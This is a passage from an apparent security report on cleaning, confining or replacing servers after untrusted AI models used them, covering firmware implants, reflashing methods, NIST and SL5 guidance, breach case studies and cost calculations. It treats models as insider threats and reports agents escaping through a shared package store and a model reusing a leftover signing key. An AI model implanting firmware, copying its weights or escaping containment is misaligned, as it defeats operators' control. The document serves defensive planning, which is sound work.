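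Network cards and drives complicate this, because some can supply start-up code or write directly to the server's memory. A technician can avoid much of the risk by taking out the removable cards and drives before the first restart. They can then clean or replace each one and put it back after the main board passes its checks. Parts soldered to the board have to stay, so the operator needs to clean them without relying on the status reports those parts produce.

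Even if one component is clean, others may not be recoverable. For example, a hard disk controller may need its own chain of trust for recovery, independent of the host's, according to a summary of NIST's firmware guidelines by the trade publication TechTarget. A server with well-protected boot firmware may therefore have no safe way to restore a drive.

The operator should confirm each part's rewrite separately instead of accepting one success message for the whole server. NVIDIA's sample inventory for the DGX B300 has 62 updatable parts. If each reflash had a 1% chance of failing unnoticed (an invented figure), there would be about a 46% chance that at least one part kept its old firmware. Old firmware is usually harmless, but a single part with an implant might be enough to reinfect others.

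A clean server can be reinfected if the operator reconnects it to a management network, switch or package store that the model also reached. The operator has to clean those first or connect the server to different ones.

### Three ways to restore firmware

An operator can rewrite firmware through the server's operating system, through its BMC, or with an external programmer, a device that attaches to a flash chip and writes to it directly.

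| Route | What does the writing | What could interfere | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The manufacturer's tool and the device's own update code | The boot firmware, the BMC or the device itself | Most devices |
| BMC | The BMC, often with the device's own update code | The BMC or the device itself | The boot firmware and, on many servers, GPUs and network cards |
| External programmer | Equipment that is not part of the server | Nothing on the server, because it is off | Flash chips with accessible pins |

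The operating system route is the easiest to automate. Using a clean operating system helps, but the suspect boot firmware still loads it. The BMC route can avoid this weakness because the BMC can often rewrite the boot firmware while the main processor is off, but it is a good choice only if the BMC is clean.

An external programmer is the most trustworthy of the three but takes the most work. A technician has to open each server, which risks damaging it, and restore that machine's serial numbers and settings, preferably from a copy made before the run. Even operators who don't use a programmer may have to open the server to move a jumper, as Miller found.

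It is sensible to rewrite the BMC and boot firmware with a hardware programmer, then boot a clean operating system and update the other devices from it. Those updates still rely on each device's own update code, which may be compromised. If a device can't produce a signed measurement afterwards and its firmware can't be read from outside, replacing it is safer than trusting the update.

### Why erasing data does not remove implants

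The best-known US guidance on reusing computer equipment is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. NIST published its second revision on 26 September 2025. Its purpose is to stop anyone from recovering the data that a device used to hold, not to make compromised hardware safe to reuse. NIST's July 2025 draft states that the concern is the recorded data "rather than the media itself".

The draft describes three methods. *Clear* overwrites the storage that a user can address, which protects against simple recovery attempts. *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but can leave the device usable. *Destroy* protects equally well and leaves the device unable to store anything.

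Cryptographic erase, a form of purging, shows the difference between the two aims most clearly. Many drives encrypt everything a user stores, so deleting the key makes all of it unreadable at once, although the scrambled data stays on the drive. This protects secrets very well but does not change the firmware in the drive's controller. Reflashing can remove an implant, but it leaves every file on the disk.

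The two aims also call for different degrees of destruction. NIST's draft warns against shredding or pulverising storage for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store data so densely that a fragment may still hold readable data. An implant is easier to destroy, since a chip in pieces can't run code. If a server held valuable weights and may also carry an implant, its storage needs the stricter treatment. Breaking the chip would be enough for a BMC that held no secrets.

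The final version contains less technical detail than earlier ones. For methods other than cryptographic erase, it refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard for erasing storage), National Security Agency specifications, or a standard the organisation itself has approved. NIST says the revision focuses on how an organisation should run a sanitisation programme, and also covers how to establish trust in a vendor's erasure commands.

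An operator can still use much of NIST's guidance on sanitising media. It includes a sample certificate for recording how someone sanitised each device, and the operator could add the firmware version, the rewriting method and the attestation result. NIST also recommends weighing the cost of cleaning against the value of the device, since destroying cheap media may cost less. The same reasoning applies to a drive or an optical module whose firmware nobody can check.

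### What the AI data-centre standards recommend

In NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson come closer to the problem. They rank threats to firmware among the most significant these data centres face, and they count AI agents as possible insiders because agents act autonomously inside the system. Their recommendations cover building and running a data centre but include no steps for cleaning an exposed server.

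For firmware, they recommend hardware roots of trust, which they consider effective against attacks on boot firmware. They combine this with zero trust, an approach that assumes breaches will happen and continuously checks every user, device and request. If one component is compromised, the others should still refuse it access to the models. This helps an operator who isn't sure a server is clean, because it limits the damage if the cleaning failed.

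Two of their other recommendations would also help with decontamination, though they make them for different reasons. The first is that a person should give final approval for actions with serious consequences, such as putting a model into production. Returning a suspect server to sensitive work is also such an action. The second is that training jobs should continue when a machine fails, because hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A system that can keep running without a broken server can also keep running while a suspect one is removed for a week of checks.

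SP 800-239 is a first draft, and NIST took public comments until 25 September 2026, so the final version may say more.

The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 aims to protect frontier models from operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, and they treat this as a form of insider threat. But they state that the revision "does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI", and they expect later revisions to address the threat more directly.

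The 4 June update, still numbered version 0.1, did not change this (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The page on adversaries, *Threat Model*, repeats the sentence word for word.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against misaligned models overlap substantially with those against hostile states. This is largely right for firmware, since a signature check works the same way whoever wrote the altered code. The overlap is smaller for hardware reuse, because a state's hackers have to break in, whereas an evaluator gives the model a server to work on and later takes that server back.

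Under the draft's rules, the most valuable weights stay in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines. An operator could extend this separation to hardware with a rule that a server used for such experiments should never move into an enclave. If the operator had to move one, it could treat the server like a new delivery from an untrusted supplier and apply the draft's checks for incoming components, which include physical inspection and tests for tampering.

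Evidence from an exposed server needs similar care. The draft requires all outside data to be held in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. Transcripts and memory copies from a hostile run could go through the same process, particularly if another AI model will read them.

### When organisations replaced hardware instead of cleaning it

In May 2023 Barracuda, a security company, found that attackers were exploiting an unknown flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters email. It sent a patch to all the appliances within days. But it continued to see malicious activity on some compromised appliances, and on 6 June it told customers to replace every compromised appliance, regardless of which patches were installed. About 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, traced the attacks back to October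 2022 and linked the group behind them to China.

The malware that Mandiant described was in the appliances' software, not in the firmware beneath it. Barracuda advised replacement anyway, because it could no longer be confident that it had removed everything. Mandiant also found that the attackers had hidden a backdoor in the saved configuration of some appliances, so a customer who restored an old backup onto a new appliance could infect it. An AI developer that replaces a server should therefore rebuild the new server's settings from records made before the run instead of copying them from the old machine.

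In 2025, attackers altered the start-up firmware of some older Cisco ASA 5500-X firewalls, and the changes survived restarts and software upgrades. On 25 September, CISA issued an emergency directive requiring federal civilian agencies to copy the memory of their internet-facing ASA firewalls and send it in for analysis by the end of the next day. If the analysis found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on. Agencies also had to permanently disconnect any ASA models whose Cisco support ended by 30 September, and update the newer ones.

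Cisco had seen the altered start-up code only on firewall models without Secure Boot and a hardware trust anchor. Under the directive, the choice between updating and removing a firewall depended on manufacturer support as well as signs of compromise. The same criteria are reasonable for servers. If the manufacturer no longer fixes a server's firmware, reflashing restores a version with lasting flaws that the next AI model can exploit.

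The most thorough case of hardware destruction was meant to eliminate secrets rather than implants. In July 2013, staff at *The Guardian* used angle grinders and drills to destroy computers holding files from Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about US and British surveillance. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. The campaign group Privacy International later examined the remains and found that the staff had destroyed the drives and also small chips on the boards, such as the keyboard and trackpad controllers.

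GCHQ did not publicly explain why it wanted those chips destroyed, so the case isn't evidence that they could carry implants. But it suggests that a capable intelligence agency thought removing the drives was not enough. Destroying the hardware did not stop *The Guardian* from reporting on the files, because other copies already existed abroad. An AI developer faces the same limit if a model has already copied a key or its own weights to another machine.

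In the Barracuda and Cisco cases, the defenders had evidence of real attacks, but an AI developer usually knows only that a model had the opportunity to attack. The cases support replacing hardware after signs of compromise or when nobody can maintain its firmware, but they don't show that every exposed server needs replacing.

### A pool that never returns to general use

A developer can avoid most of this work by keeping a dedicated pool of servers that only ever run untrusted models. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines in the middle of an incident, whereas a developer with a dedicated pool can prepare its servers beforehand:

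- It copies the flash chips and records the identity of every device.
- It turns on hardware write protection and rollback protection, and closes the channel from the host to the BMC.
- It runs the model's code only in virtual machines and gives them no direct access to physical devices.
- It removes local drives where possible and loads the operating system over a protected network.

*Guillotine*, by Mickens and colleagues, describes a design in which a model has no direct access to GPUs, network cards or storage. The model must send each request to a separate processor, which examines the request and then operates the device itself. The model therefore cannot send altered firmware to a device unless it defeats that processor. This design requires extra hardware and probably slows access to the devices.

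Blocking firmware writes also blocks security updates, so a server that stayed locked for years would accumulate known flaws. The operator therefore needs to schedule maintenance for times when no model is running. During maintenance, a technician unlocks the firmware, updates it from the trusted station and locks it again.

A dedicated pool still needs some cleaning between jobs. An implant left by one model could help the next one escape or make its test results misleading. The operator should at least reinstall the software after every job and compare the contents of the flash chips with the original copies every few months.

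Hardware can also leave a pool by accident. NIST's draft on media sanitisation notes that people send storage to vendors for repair and swap it into other systems after a failure. With failures as frequent as Guo and Tomlinson describe, a drive or network card from the pool could soon end up in an ordinary server unless staff label every part. A manufacturer might also repair a returned part and send it to another customer. The safest rule is to destroy failed parts on site, even if this means giving up a warranty claim.

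A pool with its own servers would still not be separate if it shared other services with systems outside it, such as a login system, a management network or a package store like the one through which the July agents escaped.

This arrangement suits execution servers best. It is harder to apply to inference servers, and to training systems like ROSE that also serve customers on the same GPUs. A developer with such a system would have to redesign it first.

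### What each outcome leaves to trust

| Outcome | What the operator still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Return to general use | The firmware images, the rewriting of every device, the roots of trust, and any memory that nobody could check |
| Confine to a dedicated pool | The separation of networks and shared services, the job scheduler, and the staff who move and repair parts |
| Destroy | The list of parts to destroy, the supplier of the replacements, and the settings and data that the operator carries over |

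Confinement is the better default for a server on which a model has had administrator rights, because it depends mostly on networks and procedures that the operator controls and can test. Returning the server requires confidence in facts about its chips that the operator often can't observe. An auditor can try to reach the main network from the pool of confined servers, for example, but has no comparable test for undocumented memory inside a chip. If the model stayed inside a virtual machine, replacing the software and credentials should normally be enough to return the server to general use.

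Destroying hardware makes the most sense when the operator has found an implant, or has good evidence of one, in a part that nobody can reliably rewrite. Even then, the operator should store the affected part securely until investigators have examined it, because it may be the only sample of the implant.

The operator can treat each part of a server differently. It could destroy the drives, rewrite the boot and BMC firmware from outside, and move the GPUs to the dedicated pool. This would save the most expensive parts, but the operator would have to track each one separately for the rest of its life.

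## What decontamination costs

No AI laboratory or research institute seems to have published the cost of cleaning hardware after an untrusted model has used it, or of Hugging Face's rebuild of roughly a third of its infrastructure. The nearest published figure is for searching logs. After the July incident, OpenAI used AI agents to search more than 7 billion log entries. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports an estimate from three infrastructure experts that this took $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

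The cost of cleaning the hardware therefore has to be estimated. The server and rental prices below mostly come from published sources, but the hours, labour costs and failure rates are assumptions that a developer should replace with its own figures.

### The formula and the prices

The cost of dealing with a group of exposed servers is roughly:

C = N × (h × r + w + q × v)

N is the number of servers, h is the hours each one is offline, r is the value of an hour of its time, and w is the cost of labour and tools per server. The last term covers hardware the operator has to replace, where q is the share replaced and v is the price of a server. The formula leaves out the cost of investigating what the model did, which can be larger than the cost of cleaning.

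*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives an average price of nearly $13,000 for ordinary servers, up by a third in a year. That is about $0.30 an hour over five years of use. Doubling it to allow for power, space and upkeep gives an r of $0.60 an hour.

The average may be far too low for a server that runs thousands of sandboxes, which needs a lot of memory. PC Server & Parts (2026), a reseller, found that one basic Dell server started at $23,299 in August and that a 64-gigabyte memory module for it cost almost $10,000. Large buyers presumably pay less than these list prices.

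An eight-GPU server costs about 40 times as much as the average ordinary server. Industry sources put the US price of NVIDIA's B300 server at about $550,000 in April, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (The Standard, 2026). That is reasonably close to the $570,000 to $680,000 implied by a later report, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which describes Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million as five to six times the US level.

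Rental prices give a value for r. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median price of one B300 GPU in November was $5.02 an hour reserved in advance and $9.32 an hour on demand. For eight GPUs, that is about $40 or $75 an hour. The lower figure is the better guide for a developer with long contracts or its own machines. It is also close to DataPacket's price for a server with eight slightly older GPUs, which starts at $30,209 a month, or about $41 an hour (*8 × NVIDIA B200 HGX*).

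### Twenty execution servers after an evaluation

Suppose a developer has used 20 ordinary servers to run a model's code in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer could then reinstall the software, run the full cleaning sequence with reflashing and attestation, or replace the machines.

| Treatment | Hours offline (h) | Labour and tools (w) | Share replaced (q) | Cost per server | Cost for 20 |
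|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rebuild | 4 | $50 | 0 | $52 | $1,000 |
| Full reflash with attestation | 48 | $1,000 | 2% | $1,289 | $26,000 |
| Replacement | 1,344 | $500 | 100% | $14,306 | $286,000 |

Most of the 48 hours for a reflash is waiting and manual work, since Bolted could check and start a server in minutes. The $1,000 would pay for about a day of a technician's time, including opening the server and attaching a reader to its flash chips. The 2% allows for servers that the work damages or that fail their checks afterwards.

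Labour makes up more than three-quarters of the cost of reflashing, so better tools would save more than faster checks. Time offline adds little to the cost. The table includes an eight-week wait for replacements because TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) describes much longer waits for server parts, but eight weeks of lost use costs only about $800 per server.

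An operator that runs evaluations often should also consider buying a second set of servers just for them. Twenty new servers cost about $260,000, the same as ten full cleanings. At one evaluation a month, the second set would pay for itself within a year, even allowing for a few cheap software rebuilds.

### A thousand GPU servers after a training run

The second case is a reinforcement learning run on 1,000 eight-GPU servers, in which the model's code may have reached the servers themselves.

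| Treatment | Hours offline (h) | Labour and tools (w) | Share replaced (q) | Cost per server | Cost for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rebuild | 8 | $100 | 0 | $420 | $420,000 |
| Full reflash with attestation | 96 | $3,000 | 2% | $17,840 | $17.8 million |
| Replacement | 600 | $2,000 | 100% | $576,000 | $576 million |

GPU servers need testing before they return to a large training job. In Nanos and colleagues' testing of rented clusters, performance tests take a few hours and reliability tests a few days. The 96 hours therefore allow one day for reflashing and three for tests. The table's replacement time is those four days plus a three-week wait for delivery. Supermicro's *AS -8126GS-NB3RT-01-G2 8U Rackmount H14 DP Gold Series GPU SuperServer* lists a wait of two to three weeks for a single B300 machine. An order for a thousand could take much longer, and each additional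 month would cost about $29 million in lost use.

The total depends most on q, the share of hardware replaced. At 2%, replacement accounts for $11 million of the $17.8 million. The total would fall to $6.8 million if cleaning damaged no servers, and rise to $34 million if 5% of the hardware had to be replaced. No published source gives a failure rate for reflashing servers on this scale, so an operator should try the procedure on a few machines before using it on a thousand.

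A stricter cleaning policy also raises q. About half of the updatable parts in NVIDIA's DGX B300 show no sign of supporting signed measurements, so an operator that replaced every part it could not check would spend far more than one that kept some of them.

Using the on-demand rental price instead of the reserved one would raise the reflash total by only $3.4 million. Waiting for technicians could add more. If the operator took all 1,000 servers offline at once and its technicians finished 40 a day, each server would wait 12.5 days on average, and the waiting would cost $12 million in total. Taking the servers offline in batches avoids this cost, as long as the servers still waiting their turn do no sensitive work.

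Replacement may cost less in practice than it appears to in the table, because the old servers keep most of their value if the operator moves them to a pool for untrusted models instead of destroying them. The operator then gains capacity as well as safety, although few developers would need a pool that large.

### If the model reached only the execution servers

Suppose instead that the training run exposed no GPU servers, only 160 ordinary execution servers, about as many as in one unit of DeepSeek's platform. The costs would be:

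| Servers exposed | Full reflash with attestation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU servers | $17.8 million | $576 million |
| 160 execution servers | $206,000 | $2.3 million |

Throwing away every execution server would therefore cost about an eighth as much as reflashing the GPU servers. But if each execution server needed enough memory to cost $100,000, replacing all 160 would cost about $17 million, roughly the same as reflashing the GPU servers. Reflashing the execution servers would still be much cheaper than replacing them.

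The cost of decontamination is a strong financial argument for keeping the model's code off GPU servers. Doing so helps only if the operator can show that the code stayed off them.

### When cleaning is worth its cost

Cleaning is worth its cost when:

p × L × e > C

As before, p is the chance of an implant, now in at least one server of the group, and L is the loss it would cause. The new term, e, is the share of that risk that cleaning removes. Cleaning is worthwhile when p exceeds C / (L × e).

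Suppose L is $1 billion, the invented value used earlier for stolen model weights, and that a full reflash removes 80% of the risk and replacement removes 95%. Some risk remains after replacement because an operator can carry an infected setting over to the new machine. For 20 execution servers, reflashing is worthwhile if p is above $26,000 / ($1 billion × 0.8), or about 1 in 31,000.

An operator that is considering replacement should compare it with reflashing, since the extra money buys only the extra 15 percentage points of protection:

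| Choice | Extra cost | Extra risk removed | Worthwhile if p exceeds (L = $1 billion) | Worthwhile if p exceeds (L = $10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflash 20 execution servers | $26,000 | 80% | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Replace them instead | $260,000 | 15% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| Reflash 1,000 GPU servers | $17.8 million | 80% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Replace them instead | $558 million | 15% | Never | 37% |

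"Never" means that replacement would cost more than it saved even if the server were certain to contain an implant. This assumes the operator knows nothing about where the implant is. If the operator had found one in a part that nobody could rewrite, reflashing would remove almost none of the risk, and replacing that server would be the obvious choice.

No public data establish the value of p, but an operator can still judge whether it plausibly exceeds the threshold. If a model has had administrator rights on 20 physical servers, an estimate below the threshold of 1 in 31,000 would be hard to defend, so reflashing them is easy to justify. If 1,000 GPU servers only exchanged text with a model, p seems to be far below the 2.2% threshold, and the operator would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

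Inspecting only a sample of the servers would be unreliable if few of them were compromised. If one server out of 1,000 carried an implant, a random sample of 300 would miss it 70% of the time. Sampling works better if the model attacked many servers in the same way, which is quite possible when one model used them all.

Confining exposed servers permanently to untrusted models reduces L, the loss from an implant, perhaps from $1 billion to $10 million. Reflashing the 20 execution servers would then be worthwhile only if p were above 0.3%, and reflashing the 1,000 GPU servers would not be worthwhile at any value of p.

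### The Economic Development Administration

Assuming the worst about an infection can be expensive, as one US government agency has shown. In December 2011, the Department of Homeland Security warned the Commerce Department of a possible malware infection at two of its agencies, one of them the Economic Development Administration (EDA), which has about 170 staff. Commerce's response team first gave EDA the impression that 146 of its 250 components were infected. The true number was two, but EDA misunderstood the correction, according to Federal News Network's *EDA's overreaction to cyber attack highlights every agency's challenge*.

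In January 2012 EDA had its systems cut off from the building's network, which left its staff without their usual email and web access. A security contractor it hired reported in April that it had found no sign of extremely persistent malware or of a targeted attack. EDA's chief information officer still judged the risk of such malware great enough to justify destroying all of the agency's equipment. According to the auditors' account, quoted in *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak* (Lewis, 2013), staff destroyed desktops, printers, cameras, keyboards and mice worth more than $170,000, and stopped by 1 August only because the money had run out. They had planned to destroy another $3 million worth.

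The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2013) concludes that EDA spent more than $2.7 million unnecessarily on recovering from a common malware infection. Fox News' *Too much?* gives the auditors' breakdown:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Temporary computer systems | $1.06 million |
| Security contractor's investigation | $823,000 |
| Contractors for long-term recovery | $688,000 |
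| Equipment destroyed | $170,000 |
| Work of destroying it | $4,300 |

The destruction accounts for only about 6% of the money, although it made the case famous. Most of the rest went on investigating the supposed infection and working without the normal systems. The contractor's fee comes to about $3,300 for each of EDA's components. This is close to the $3,000 assumed above for labour on a GPU server, although the fee paid for investigation, not reflashing.

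EDA could have recovered for much less money. When the Commerce Department finally took over, it used services it already had to restore almost all of EDA's systems in just over five weeks, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013). The other affected agency removed its malware within weeks, and government officials turned down EDA's request for a further $26 million, according to CNNMoney (2013).

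EDA's chief information officer applied the strong form of the assumption that hardware stays compromised. Some malware does survive cleaning, so the idea was not absurd. But the officer mistakenly kept acting as if p were high after the evidence for that was gone. Even if p had been 1%, destroying $3 million of equipment would have made sense only to prevent a loss of more than $300 million, which is hard to imagine at an agency of that size.

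An AI developer that gave administrator rights on a server to a model has better grounds for suspicion than EDA had. But it could easily make the same mistake if it quarantined servers without deciding what evidence would justify releasing them. It should write down the conditions for release before the run, when nobody is under pressure to defend an earlier decision.

### Delay, scarcity and the temptation to skip cleaning

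The price of a server-hour can badly understate the cost of delay. Taking an ordinary execution server offline for two days costs about $29. But if a developer cannot release a model until those servers finish an evaluation, and the release would earn a hypothetical $1 million a day, a two-day delay would cost $2 million. That is nearly 80 times the cost of reflashing all 20 servers, which is a good reason to keep spare servers.

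OpenAI's response to the July incident gives some idea of how long such delays can last. It paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also stopped research-cluster workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume (Virtualization Review, *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards*, 2026). Some training and evaluation of its Astra model had to wait for environments that met the new security requirements (Outlook Business, *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI paused this work to strengthen isolation, not to clean hardware. Still, if a two-week pause left 1,000 eight-GPU servers idle, the lost time would be worth $13 million, about three-quarters of the cost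 of reflashing them.

A developer may also be unable to rent substitutes at a reasonable price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand GPUs were sold out in early 2026 and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The market was still tight in November, when Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings. Replacements are also becoming more expensive. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that the increase will apply in many cases from early 2027. A 15% rise would add more than $80 million to the cost of replacing 1,000 servers.

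All of this gives developers a reason to skip cleaning. The team that wants its servers back sees the cost immediately, while an implant might do no visible harm for months, and people might never trace that harm to the skipped cleaning. Leftovers from a run can matter sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a second OpenAI model reused a signing key left over from a run.

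The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If nine-tenths of the damage would fall on customers or other companies, a developer that counted only its own share would reflash the 1,000 GPU servers only if p were above 22%, rather than 2.2%. Liability laws or customer contracts could shift more of the loss back to the developer. A simpler precaution is to budget and schedule cleaning for each run from the start, so that nobody has to argue for it while other teams are waiting for the servers.
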